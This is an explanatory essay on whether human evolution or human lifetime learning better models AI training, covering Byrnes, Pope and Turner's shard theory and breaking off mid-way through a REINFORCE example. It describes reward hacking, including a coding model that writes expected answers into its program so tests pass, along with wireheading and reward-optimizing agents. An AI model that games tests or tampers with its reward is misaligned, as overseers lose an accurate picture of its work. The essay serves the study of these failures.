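# Human learning from reward as a model for AI training

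## The comparison and the terms it uses

Current AI systems get their abilities from training. Engineers write a program that tries a model out on some task, scores the result, adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it would have scored a little better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Because nobody writes the finished behaviour by hand, it is hard to know what the system will aim for in a situation unlike the ones it trained on. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend) have argued for years about what a system comes to want when it is trained on some signal. Here, a system "wants" an outcome if its choices steer towards that outcome across many different situations, whether or not it feels anything.

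No accepted theory answers this question, so people reason from cases in which something similar has already happened. Two obvious ones are human evolution and the learning each person does in a lifetime. Natural selection acted on human ancestors for millions of years by one criterion, the spread of genes, but humans mostly do not care about spreading their genes. Each human brain learns partly from reward signals that arise inside it, and the person comes to care about things such as friends, dogs, football or God.

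Alignment researchers have often compared AI training to human evolution, usually as a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argued in 2022 that human motives diverged from reproductive success once humans were capable enough to invent things like contraception, and he expects something similar from AI. Others answer that learning within a single human lifetime is the better guide. Some of them also find this comparison much more comforting, since most people form lasting attachments and do not spend their days trying to stimulate their own reward systems.

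### Reward, and what a learner makes of it

Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) uses a program that plays Pac-Man as its running example, which can also explain most of the terms here. Byrnes is a physicist by training who now works on AI safety and brain algorithms. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can learn and reason across the whole range of subjects that people can. The Pac-Man program has two algorithms. One takes in the pixels and outputs moves, and the other repeatedly edits the first in ways that tend to raise its score.

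The algorithm that chooses moves is called the policy, a learned rule that turns a situation into probabilities of actions. When a ghost approaches from the left, a half-trained policy might go right seven times in ten. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward a situation produces. Here a programmer wrote it, and it might give ten points for a pellet and minus five hundred for meeting a ghost. The reward signal is the feedback on a particular occasion, such as the ten points for one pellet. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning.

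People have rough counterparts to all of it. Innate reward circuitry, a set of genetically specified circuits mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, issues reward signals when a hungry person eats or a careless one touches a stove. It stands in for the reward function. (How much else these circuits do is a matter of dispute, and Byrnes thinks the answer is "a great deal".)

Credit assignment is the step in learning that identifies which earlier thoughts or actions a reward should strengthen or weaken. When Pac-Man meets a ghost, for example, it picks out which of the last forty moves was the mistake. Byrnes gives a human example in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AGI that he first published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026. If a woman named Tessa punches him in the stomach, he may flinch the next time he sees her, but if he mistook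 her for her identical twin Jessa, he will flinch at Jessa. He learns something different in each case, even though the pain is the same. He attributes superstitions to the same kind of error. A reward signal therefore does not by itself determine what the learner learns, and much of the argument over human and machine values is about what else determines it.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, complicate the comparison because reward enters their training late. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. When it sees "The capital of France is", the update makes "Paris" a more probable next word. Training by reward comes afterwards. For example, the model writes several answers to a maths problem, a checker gives a point to each correct one, and the update makes the steps behind those answers more likely. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast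 AXRP, Quintin Pope compared pretraining with the brain's constant prediction of what its senses will deliver next. He argued that most of cognition in both humans and models comes from this kind of prediction, with a small amount of reinforcement learning on top to direct it towards something useful. He also noted that human reward circuits are active from birth, whereas language models usually get reward only at the end of training.

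### Wireheading, reward hacking and reward optimizers

Wireheading means producing the reward signal directly, without the things that normally cause it. A person wireheads if she presses a switch that sends current through an electrode into her reward circuits. An AI system wireheads if it rewrites its reward function to return the largest number the computer can store.

Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Byrnes repeats an old story about a Soviet shoe factory where the bonus depended on how many shoes were made from a limited supply of leather, so the managers produced huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. His AI example is a boat in the video game *Coast Runners* that ignored the race and scored points by spinning in circles, on fire. Some writers also count wireheading as reward hacking, since it too defeats the purpose. But the boat did not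 tamper with the scoring code. It earned its points under the rule the programmers had written, which was a poor stand-in for what they wanted.

Calling something a reward optimizer is a claim about its preferences, which a single act rarely reveals. The test is whether, when forced to choose, it reliably takes reward without the task over the task without the reward. For example, a mountaineer could either sit on her sofa with a device that fires her reward circuits exactly as the summit would, or reach the real summit with those circuits silent for the day. If she picks the sofa, and makes the same kind of choice about her children and her work, she is a reward optimizer. An AI example is a robot whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in the bin. Left alone with the rubbish and the button, a reward optimizer would press the button and leave the rubbish where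 it is.

People often confuse reward hacking, wireheading and being a reward optimizer. A coding model that writes the expected answers straight into its program so that the tests pass has hacked its reward, but it may not care about reward. It might want the tests to pass, or just have a habit of cutting corners. Similarly, someone who tries an electrode that stimulates the brain's reward system once, out of curiosity, has wireheaded but isn't a reward optimizer in any worrying sense.

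### Two mappings

The evolution comparison matches natural selection with the training process and the human with the trained model. Natural selection edits the brain's algorithm, through the genome, in a direction that tends to raise inclusive genetic fitness, which is the spread of an organism's genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Byrnes proposed a different analogy, "genome = code", which matches the genome with the repository of program code, learning within one lifetime with the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts with the trained agent. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers who write the code.

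| In AI | Evolution as the guide | One lifetime as the guide |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers | No counterpart | Evolution |
| The program code, including the reward function | No close counterpart | The genome, including its plan for the innate reward circuitry |
| The training run | Natural selection over many generations | Learning between birth and death |
| The criterion that training applies | Inclusive genetic fitness | Signals from the innate reward circuitry |
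| The trained model | The human brain | How an adult thinks and acts |

As Byrnes defines it, the evolution comparison consists of three claims about how people will build AGI: an automated search will find the algorithm, the search rather than the engineers will do most of the real design work, and the algorithm will be intelligent without further help from the search. He doubts that all three will be true. Engineers who wanted flying machines studied wings and air rather than breeding designs over many generations. Humans also invented every learning algorithm in wide use, apart from some adjustable settings. He thinks this is because automated search suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run, like one that recognises trucks in photographs, since a computer can try them out millions of times. Search suits learning algorithms less well because they take a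 huge amount of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles.

Byrnes points out that "adult" is only an approximate match for "trained model" when a system stops learning after training, because adults never stop. Even to follow a conversation, a person has to keep updating what he knows, and without that he would be like an amnesiac. A model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, answers questions with its learned numbers frozen. Byrnes took this as a sign that AGI would probably learn continuously, as people do.

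### Misaligned with what?

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between what a trained system pursues and the criterion used to train it. The explainer *Inner Alignment* gives a deliberately contrived example in which a model is trained to find the shortest path through mazes, but might instead search for the shortest path to the next red door, and then the next. Both searches produce the same behavior in mazes where red doors mark the best route, but not in other mazes. Byrnes gives a less artificial example, the difference between being punished for lying and being punished for getting caught lying. A learner who has been caught in every lie so far has no evidence to tell which one is being punished.

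Outer misalignment is a different failure, in which the reward function does not match what the designer intended, as in the shoe factory example.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, introduced both terms for the evolution picture, and Byrnes later reused them for the lifetime picture. He warns readers not to confuse the two uses. The warning is needed because a person can be misaligned with genetic fitness in the first picture and with their innate reward circuitry in the second. A couple who use contraception so that they can travel are misaligned with genetic fitness. A man who understands that an electrode would give him more reward than his family does, but doesn't want it, is misaligned with his innate reward circuitry. A person can also be aligned with one and badly misaligned with the other. Someone who lives for a drug that drives the reward circuits may be following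 those circuits closely while severely reducing their fitness. Raising nine children out of joyless duty greatly increases a person's fitness but brings them little reward.

There is a decent case that the second kind is not really misalignment. Natural selection favoured reward circuits that worked, given how brains in fact responded to them. This never required anyone to maximize the circuits' output, so it seems odd to fault a person for not doing so. Alex Turner, Pope's main collaborator, has replied that the circuits still supply a criterion by which some behaviour gets stronger and some gets weaker, whether that criterion is one number or a dozen, and that people visibly pursue something other than a high score on it. This looks largely like a dispute over the word "misalignment". The lifetime comparison needs only a gap between what people pursue and what would score highly, and that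 gap exists whatever one calls it.

The gap may be a good thing. On Byrnes's account, part of the brain learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring, and people act on the plans with the highest predictions. An agent whose predictions are inaccurate is inner-misaligned by definition, but an agent with perfectly accurate predictions would expect a very high reward from breaking into its reward circuitry and turning it up to the maximum, so it would do so. Byrnes therefore rejects the idea that inner alignment is always desirable. He would want to prevent an update that makes an AI more eager to hack its own reward, even though the update improves the AI's predictions.

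### Where the proposal came from, and who holds it now

Byrnes's 2021 essay forecast which of two ways of building AGI was more likely, because he wanted safety researchers to prepare for it. He said he had no idea which would be easier to make safe, and he expected very difficult inner alignment problems in both.

The optimism came from Pope, who wrote in reply to a forum question about his most significant change of mind in the past year that he had become a lot more hopeful about alignment within two weeks. He argued that humans are misaligned with evolution and with their own reward circuitry, yet they are the only things known to have human values. He concluded that inner misalignment is the only process that has ever produced such values, and that the useful question is how to bring about a misalignment that turns out well. One reader compared this to firing a gun a second time and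 expecting the bullet to hit the first one, whose landing place represents human values. Turner answered that Pope wanted to copy the process that leads from reward circuitry to values in a single brain, not to repeat evolution. This answers part of the objection, but it leaves open how far the result depends on the particular circuits that evolution supplied, which an AI developer would have to replace.

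Pope and Turner then set out the view in a series of posts between July and September 2022, including their theory of "shards", learned influences on decisions that are active in situations like those in which they earned reward. Turner credits Pope with the underlying habit of asking how humans already get through any given alignment puzzle. The post most relevant to the choice of comparison is *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, from 13 August. In it, Pope (2022) grants that AI training, human learning and evolution differ in many specific ways. He claims only that, on balance, human learning is the closer match to AI training, and adds that billions of human lives provide far more evidence than evolution does.

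Pope was still making this point in April 2023, when *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argued that humanity's sudden leap in ability had causes peculiar to evolution. The "sharp left turn" is the feared moment when an AI's abilities grow rapidly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. In the AXRP interview that June, he made the stronger claim that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the same underlying process as people do. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph gets every pixel right, but a second painter will also reproduce some of the brush texture and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Turner still thinks that training by reward will not, on its own, tend to produce reward optimizers, but he rates the danger higher than he did in 2022 because language models have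 already learned what reward is before they receive any.

Byrnes has kept the mapping and become one of the more worried people in the debate. The Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses his division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers it, and his view that alignment research should study how the second steers the first. Byrnes now treats the design of reward functions as a research priority, according to a summary posted under *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. He believes that any reward function based only on outward behaviour will produce a badly misaligned AGI, and in July 2026 he published a Q&A entitled *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. In *The technical alignment problem*, he argues that today's chatbots get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, in a way that has no parallel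 in biology, so their fairly good behaviour is no guide to how a system that learns as a brain does would behave. Pope, by contrast, thinks these chatbots already learn much as a brain does.

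## Why human learning is said to fit better than evolution

In his warning from evolution, Yudkowsky treats humans' indifference to genetic fitness as the only known case of what hard training on an exact criterion produces. Pope replies in an August 2022 post that every living person is another case, which adds several billion, because each person's values come from a learning process, reward circuits and an environment. On Pope's view, people are therefore evidence of how a training criterion relates to the values a trained system ends up with.

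Pope wants to predict an AI's values from its learning process, reward function and training environment. He first makes a general point about causes, then gives five reasons for thinking that human learning is better evidence than evolution.

### Screening off

One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the outcome. Suppose you know a cake's exact recipe, its ingredients and how the oven behaved. Hearing that the recipe came from a grandmother who disliked sugar then tells you nothing new about the cake. Pope thinks evolution is in the grandmother's position. It shaped people's learning process and reward circuitry, and these, together with the environment, shaped their values. Write V for a person's values, L for the learning process, C for the reward circuitry, E for the environment and H for the evolutionary history. The claim is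 then

P(V | L, C, E, H) = P(V | L, C, E).

This is hard to deny, since evolutionary history can only affect a living person through what it left in her body and her surroundings. But the equation only helps someone who knows C, and neuroscientists have no complete list of what the human hypothalamus and brainstem reward, or how strongly. As long as C is partly unknown, H still carries information about V. If the recipe is lost, the grandmother's dislike of sugar is a pretty good clue that the cake wasn't sweet. Similarly, a biologist who had never seen a reward circuit could guess from ancestral conditions that people would like sugar and would care more about their own children than about strangers'.

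AI developers are better placed in this respect, because they write the reward function and can read it. But the values they intend might not survive two steps, first when developers translate their intentions into a reward function, and then when training on that function shapes the AI's values. A human lifetime is evidence about only the second step, since people don't design their own reward circuitry, while evolution has a rough counterpart to both steps.

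Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, raised a related worry in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He asked why, if a system's values depend so heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, anyone should feel better about developers who keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques. Pope found this baffling, because he couldn't see where else a system's values would come from. He said that a known training setup screens off the programmers, just as known circuitry screens off evolution. The two men mostly agree about what causes a system's values, but they disagree about how well developers will choose the training setup, which the screening-off argument doesn't address.

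### Two levels of optimization

Pope's first reason for preferring the human comparison is that AI training directly changes how the AI thinks, as learning does for a person. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the numbers inside the network. Natural selection instead changes genes, which lay out a learning process and some reward circuits, and learning then changes how a person thinks. A gene can't refer to the concept of a dog in a child's brain, because the child hasn't learned it yet, so genes have to influence values indirectly.

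In his 2023 essay, Pope describes how each generation is born, learns throughout its life and dies, and how differences in reproduction then slightly shift the mix of genes. If a brain makes two updates per second, which he considers conservative, and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each round of selection. Nearly all of that learning disappears at death, apart from whatever culture passes on. Selection also doesn't correct people during their lives when they start learning the wrong thing.

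Pope objects to the way people often tell the evolution story, with the ancestral environment as training, the modern world as deployment, and human behaviour going wrong when conditions changed. No living person trained in the ancestral environment. A hunter who learned to love gazelle meat and a child who learned to love ice cream are the results of two separate training runs of roughly the same system on different data. The child ate ice cream, got a reward and became more likely to eat it again, as one would predict from the reward, so this is not an example of a trained system behaving unexpectedly in a new situation.

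Pope infers that an AI could only go wrong in this way if it did the bad thing during training and was rewarded for it. Developers can watch for that and change the data and the rewards, while evolution could do neither. The obvious objection, which I think is a good one, is that developers do reward the wrong thing, as with the burning boat in *Coast Runners*, because they pick a reward that is simple to compute and only later find out what behaviour it favours. If Pope is right about ice cream, it is an example of outer rather than inner misalignment, but outer misalignment is still a problem.

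AI development also has an outer loop, in which engineers try an architecture and a reward, examine the resulting model, discard it and try again. But Pope doubts that all the tuning behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used as much computing power as the final training run. Most of the optimization therefore went into a model that OpenAI kept, whereas in evolution each learner goes through a billion updates and is then lost. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some readers wonder whether this brings back the second level, with each chain as a short lifetime. The resemblance is loose, because training can adjust the model according to what it wrote at each step, while selection can't copy an organism's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each new chain with everything that training has taught it.

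Pope refers readers to Byrnes for a fuller case that the processes are similar, but *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* supports only part of his argument. Byrnes expects engineers to build something like the brain's learning algorithm and mostly ignore the rest of the brain, including the way it calculates reward, since an AI doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or recoil from spiders. They would write their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and obvious, and adjust it by trial and error. If Byrnes is right, the AI's learning algorithm will resemble a person's, but its reward function won't. Values depend on both, so a similar learning process is weaker evidence of similar values than it first appears.

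The other similarity Pope points to is size. The human genome has about three billion letters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and a human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Pope concludes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size and its performance, that the number of parameters matters a lot to how a system learns, so he prefers to compare big systems with other big systems. This is reasonable to a degree, but scaling laws come from comparing networks that engineers trained in much the same way, and they predict only performance. Parameter count alone doesn't determine how a model behaves, since developers can train one copy of a model to be polite and another to be insulting without changing its size.

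### Billions of people with nearly the same genome

The second reason is that human learning provides more evidence than evolution does. The human species evolved only once, but billions of people have lived, each with a somewhat different learning process, reward circuitry and environment, and each person is a data point on how rewards turn into values.

The trouble is that these billions of people aren't independent. Any two of them share almost all of their DNA, and with it most of the plan for their reward circuits. Statisticians have a simple formula for what this does to a sample. If every pair among n observations has a correlation of r, their average is as informative as the average of

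n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent observations. For large n this comes to about 1/r. With eight billion people and a correlation of only 0.1, the sample is worth about ten independent cases. Nobody knows the right value of r here, and it depends on the question. For someone asking how upbringing changes what people value, the correlation may be low and the billions really help. For someone asking what happens when a learner gets a very different reward function, it is close to one.

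Pope does think that reward circuitry varies between people. In the AXRP interview he rejects the idea that people are born as blank slates, and says his starting guess for any behavioural trait is half genetic and half environmental. He thinks genes have this influence largely by adjusting the reward circuits. For instance, people whose circuits reward sugar more strongly are more likely to grow up loving sweets. This variation is useful evidence about what happens when a familiar reward gets stronger or weaker, but we can learn much less from it about unfamiliar rewards. For example, AIs are commonly rewarded when a computer program passes its tests, and nobody is born with a circuit that rewards this.

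Counting evolution as a single case is also a bit unfair. Natural selection also produced crows, wolves and octopuses, and none of them pursues genetic fitness as such. Including animals adds cases of both processes, since each species is a case of selection and each animal is a case of learning within a lifetime. Reinforcement learning began partly as a theory of how animals learn. Animals also provide a much wider range of reward circuits, because a cat's differ from a dog's far more than one person's differ from another's. Anyone convinced by the second reason should probably want to study more species before studying more people.

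Pope's third reason is that the differences among people cover more of the space of possible minds than the single evolutionary path that led to humans does. Critics had said that human learning occupies a tiny corner of that space, so observations of people may not carry over to AI. Pope agrees that this greatly limits what we can conclude about AI from studying people, but says the problem is worse for evolution.

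Human learning may well be a better model than evolution and still be a poor one. Someone would learn more about the weather on Mars from a thousand weather stations in Belgium than from one, but still very little. The second and third reasons also both rely on the fact that there are many people and they differ, so they shouldn't count as fully separate support. And some things hardly vary among people. Everyone has a body and starts life helpless, and almost nobody becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. If people's values depend on these conditions, comparing people won't reveal it, and an AI may not share any of those conditions.

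### What researchers can observe

Pope's fourth reason is that human learning is easier to study than human evolution. Humans evolved long ago, in conditions that scientists can only partly reconstruct. Nobody is sure which pressures made humans so intelligent, let alone how strongly each one acted on the traits behind their values. Human learning is happening everywhere now, so researchers can watch it and even intervene in it.

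The parts of human learning that matter most to the comparison, the reward circuitry and the credit assignment, are the hardest to study. A psychologist can record a child's upbringing and ask thirty years later what the adult cares about, but she can't record every reward signal in between or see which thoughts each one strengthened. No ethics board would let her alter some children's reward circuits to see what difference it made. This gap in the evidence weakened the screening-off argument.

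Biologists can also study evolution through some experiments. In the AXRP interview, Pope describes one in which researchers punish groups of beetles for breeding too quickly. He says people tend to predict, wrongly, that the beetles will nobly restrain themselves. He uses the example to show how human values influence people's predictions, but it also shows that biologists can apply selection to a fast-breeding species and observe the result.

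AI training is easier to study than either human learning or evolution. A researcher can train the same model ten times with ten reward functions, save a copy at every stage and examine its internals. This lets her observe the process she wants to predict, at least in a smaller or earlier version, without relying on an analogy with biology. Anyone who prefers human learning to evolution because it is easier to study therefore has a stronger reason to prefer experiments on AI systems to both.

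### A concept that no ancestor had

Pope calls the fifth reason extremely important. He argues that natural selection had almost no chance of producing people who care about inclusive genetic fitness, regardless of how hard it is in general to give a learner a particular value.

Selection can change a trait only if individuals differ in it. Breeders express this as R = h²S, where S is how far the animals chosen as parents differ from the average in some trait, h² is the share of the trait's variation that offspring inherit from their parents' genes, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. If every animal has the trait to the same degree, S is zero and nothing changes. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none of them valued it more than any other did, and selection could not favor those who valued it more.

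Turner explained to Pope why the concept had to come first. On their account, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. A child who thinks about a lollipop, gets it and enjoys it can come to value lollipops. Someone who never thinks about genetic fitness can't come to value it, because no reward ever arrives while they are thinking about it. Pope also quotes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which makes a similar point about information. Early humans couldn't work out from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their fitness, so to value fitness they would have needed an inborn model of both. Specifying that model would take a lot of genetic information, far more than specifying a preference for food or against pain, which the senses register directly.

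Pope concludes that AI developers don't face the same obstacle, because it is usually easy to form concepts of the things people value. This has become more plausible with language models, which learn concepts such as honesty and kindness in pretraining. But they also learn the concept of reward there, as Turner worries, so reward is equally available for them to value. On Pope's account, having the right concept is necessary, but the fifth reason doesn't show that it is sufficient.

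Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, but this doesn't fully explain the human case either, because they did have the idea of their own children and could count them. Selection could in principle have favoured people who put the number of surviving children above everything else. Instead, many people want children and care about their family line, but many of the same people use contraception once they can. One explanation is that it is hard to train any agent on a goal when feedback comes rarely or only after the agent's death. Food, sex, love and revenge give feedback often, so rewards for these were easier to build on.

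That explanation is encouraging if what we want from AI is more like food and love than like a count of great-grandchildren, but some of it isn't. Many people want to do what is right, though philosophers still disagree about what that is, and others care about how things will go thousands of years from now. People came to hold such values with the help of a long cultural history, and one suggestion is that AI could acquire them by imitating the human reasoning that leads to them. The fifth reason doesn't support that suggestion, which would need its own evidence.

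Suppose, though, that Pope is right and humans were bound to end up indifferent to genetic fitness. Bayes's rule then gives a clear answer about what their indifference teaches us. Let G be the hypothesis that trained systems generally end up with goals unlike their training criterion. The evidence for G depends on the ratio

P(humans ignore fitness | G) / P(humans ignore fitness | not G).

If no ancestor could have valued fitness, both probabilities are close to one, so their ratio is too, and the human case barely changes our opinion of G. Pope reasoned the same way about humanity's leap in ability in his exchange with Mowshowitz. This reasoning removes a reason for pessimism about AI but doesn't add a reason for optimism.

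Mowshowitz answered that this can't be quite right. If humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously and strongly, everyone would have taken it as good news about AI, so the fact that they didn't must be at least slightly bad news. Pope said that such a world is practically impossible and would break nearly all his models. They can both be right, because the fact that humans don't pursue fitness can be evidence for G but very weak evidence. Suppose someone initially gives G a probability of 50%, thinks humans had a one-in-a-thousand chance of pursuing fitness, and would have dropped G entirely if they had. Seeing that they don't should then raise G to only 50.05%. The disagreement is over the one-in-a-thousand figure. Someone who thinks evolution could easily have made people obsessed with their number of descendants would put it much higher.

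### Sixty, four and thirty-six

Pope ended his case with rough numbers, which he described as not very deeply considered. When predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training criterion, he gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and 4% to evolution. The other 36% went to sources including economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and current results in machine learning.

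One reader took these figures to mean that human values are only 4% genetic, and asked whether a snake with human intelligence, brought up among people, would then be 96% aligned with humanity. Pope said it would not. The percentages measure how useful each source is for prediction, not where human values come from. The snake would lack human reward circuitry, so it would probably learn to value very different things from the same upbringing. His answer also points to the main weakness in the 60% figure. If different reward circuitry would change the result that much, then observations of people mostly show what human circuitry does, and AI systems don't have that circuitry.

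Pope later added a note to the post saying that he had learned more about deep learning theory and about inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and that his weights had shifted "quite a lot" towards current results in machine learning. He gave no new figures. The change fits his fourth reason, since evidence is easiest to get in machine learning.

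In a footnote to his April 2023 essay, Pope also made a more modest claim for human learning. He wrote that he didn't consider it that informative, only far more informative than evolution, which he called "a stupidly low bar". Two months later, in the AXRP interview, he compared deep learning, in which he included learning in the human brain, to quantum mechanics, where analogies with everyday objects often mislead people. He still wanted AI to form values as people do. But if he believes that deep learning is very hard to understand by analogy, he can't rely heavily on any comparison, including the one with human learning.

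Even in 2022, Pope didn't claim that the comparison makes inner alignment easy. He thought people are misaligned with their own reward circuitry, and he gave this a testable meaning. People in surroundings unlike those in which they learned will often predictably miss out on reward, because they keep acting on the values they already have. Most people, for example, wouldn't press a button that gave them endless reward but killed a relative.

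Pope does claim that values have a fairly simple relation to rewards, which the evolution comparison hides. People's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding so far. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer, and Pope doubts that giving this person enormous power would change that. He allows that it depends on the person, and that many people would damage themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds. He claims only that greater ability does not, by itself, make someone's values unrecognisable.

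No one has ever had that kind of power, so this last step is a guess, though a fairly natural one. And it helps only if the early rewards were for the right things. A child praised only for winning may well grow up to care about winning, and more power wouldn't necessarily change that either.

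## How reward could build values without a desire for reward

A child who gets praise for winning could grow up to care about winning or about praise. An adult who cares about winning is happy to win a race that nobody watched, while one who cares about praise would settle for everyone wrongly believing she had won. Pope's optimism depends on the first outcome being the usual one. He and Turner have proposed a mechanism that would make it so, in which reward shapes what a person wants without making her want reward.

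### The baby and the juice

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) rests on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out locally random. Genes set its large-scale layout and how it learns, but not the individual connections within a small patch, so a newborn has no ready-made circuit for juice or dogs. The second is that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense, which Pope compares with pretraining. This gradually builds a model of the world without needing reward. The third is that the brain also does reinforcement learning, with innate reward circuitry that responds to simple things such as sugar on the tongue.

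The assumption about the cortex is the most disputed, because it suggests that genes can't attach a reward directly to a concept the child hasn't learned yet.

Their main example is a baby whose reward circuitry responds to the taste of juice. At first the baby has reflexes and flails its arms. One day it happens to grab a juice pouch and bring it to its mouth, and the sugar triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the link between seeing a pouch and grabbing it. After a few repeats the baby reaches for any pouch it sees, but this learned response isn't triggered if someone moves the pouch behind the baby's back.

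Meanwhile, predictive learning has taught the baby that things still exist when they are out of sight. If she turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, the reward strengthens turning towards remembered juice. A toddler can also imagine crawling to the kitchen and what she would find there. Her past rewards now make her favour imagined plans that end in juice. By this stage, several juice-related influences shape the child's decisions, one for a pouch in her hand, another for a pouch in the cupboard, and another for an adult who could be persuaded to fetch one. Pope and Turner call these influences together a juice shard.

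They also write that a shard "bids" for plans, meaning only that it makes some plans more likely and others less likely, not that it is a little person in the brain. Turner guesses that even elaborate shards share one model of the world. One reader noticed that a popular account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, is very similar to their account of shards. The lamprey's brain regions for fleeing, feeding and mating send signals of different strengths, and a structure deep in the brain lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. This gives some support to the idea of competing influences, but not to the idea that reward created them, since the lamprey's could be largely inborn.

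The same account is meant to cover values other than a liking for sugar. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher, uses friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, the smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke.

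Suppose the juice drinker grows up, reads some neuroscience and learns that an electrode could activate the reward circuits that juice used to activate. She may correctly predict that having it fitted would produce an enormous reward. But in the future she imagines with the electrode, she drinks less juice and sees less of her friends. The influences that reward built in her respond to juice and friends, so they count against the plan. No influence in her responds to reward as such, because she spent her childhood thinking about juice and had never heard of reward circuits.

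This explanation depends on people encountering juice decades before they learn the concept of reward. It also doesn't account for much of adult life. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, a critique from psychology and neuroscience, finds that shards resemble conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue, but objects that the theory ignores top-down influences that could make values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone who reads that juice rots teeth may stop wanting it at breakfast, at parties and in the supermarket all at once, without having had a bad experience with it. Turner has said that he and Pope meant to explain the simple values first and the abstract ones later.

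### Turner's argument about reward

Turner applied the same reasoning to AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Many specialists believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. Turner had believed this himself while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. He later reported arguing about it with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who was incredulous that anyone disagreed.

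Turner makes two claims. The first is that training by reward won't make an agent care mainly about its reward signal. The second is that a reward function determines which behaviour gets stronger in training, although people tend to read it as a statement of how good each outcome is. Because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that anyone would want, he proposes replacing it with "cognition-updater".

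The new name changes how the case of the rubbish-collecting robot looks. The robot has worked out that its trainer's button changes it, so if it pressed the button, it would become more inclined to press it again. Turner asks why it would want that. Every update so far has strengthened its ways of spotting, gripping and binning rubbish, and none gives it a reason to turn itself into a button-presser.

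He does describe how a reward optimizer could arise. Someone out for pizza with friends usually thinks about the friends, the shop and the slice, and the reward strengthens those thoughts. If the person instead thinks "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment can strengthen that thought, making the person a little more like someone who cares about reward. But the person still had to think about the shop to find it, so their interest in pizza gets stronger too.

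One might ask why a beginner wouldn't think about reward from the start. Turner replies that if the robot works in a blue room, one could equally ask why it doesn't think "binning this rubbish will lead to a blue wall". The comparison is imperfect, because the wall is blue whether or not the robot does its job, whereas reward varies with the robot's behaviour and drives every update.

His better reply is that selection alone can't make the robot care about reward in particular. Suppose the robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and didn't produce creatures who pursue it. He needs only one counterexample to the rule that selecting for something produces agents who want it, so he can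 use evolution here, even if that may seem odd for Pope's collaborator.

That argument depends heavily on the reward matching the task exactly, and critics pointed out that the two nearly always differ slightly. An AI that learns from human ratings, for example, can usually get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like than by just doing the job well, so training favours the AI that thinks about the rating. Byrnes agreed that this holds if other things are equal, but said they often aren't, because a learning method may favour one solution for other reasons even when another earns slightly more reward.

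Turner also admits that some people care about reward for its own sake, and calls this the strongest remaining evidence that AI systems might. In a footnote, he says he thinks most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, but if the two are closely related, most people pass his test for a reward optimizer when only pizza is at stake. He claims that such motives are secondary, and expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward but more about the things they first learned to pursue through it.

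Turner later narrowed the claim. He originally held that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he conceded that this isn't true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. "Model-free" means that the designers didn't build in a component for predicting what an action will lead to, and "policy-gradient" means that training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Turner got much of his confidence from the human case, but the narrower claim no longer covers it, because people plan ahead when something important is at stake.

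### Three actions and one update

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, shows both why Turner's argument works and where it is fragile. Suppose a policy has three actions. It takes juice with probability 0.9, idles with probability 0.099 and presses a reward button with probability 0.001. Juice earns 1, idling earns 0 and the button earns 10. The policy holds a score θ for each action, and an action's probability is proportional to e^θ. After each try, the score of every action a changes by

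Δθ(a) = α (r − b) (1[a] − π(a)).

Here r is the reward, π(a) is the action's current probability, and 1[a] is 1 if the policy just took action a and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α is 0.1. The baseline b is the average reward, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.91. Actions with rewards above the baseline become more likely.

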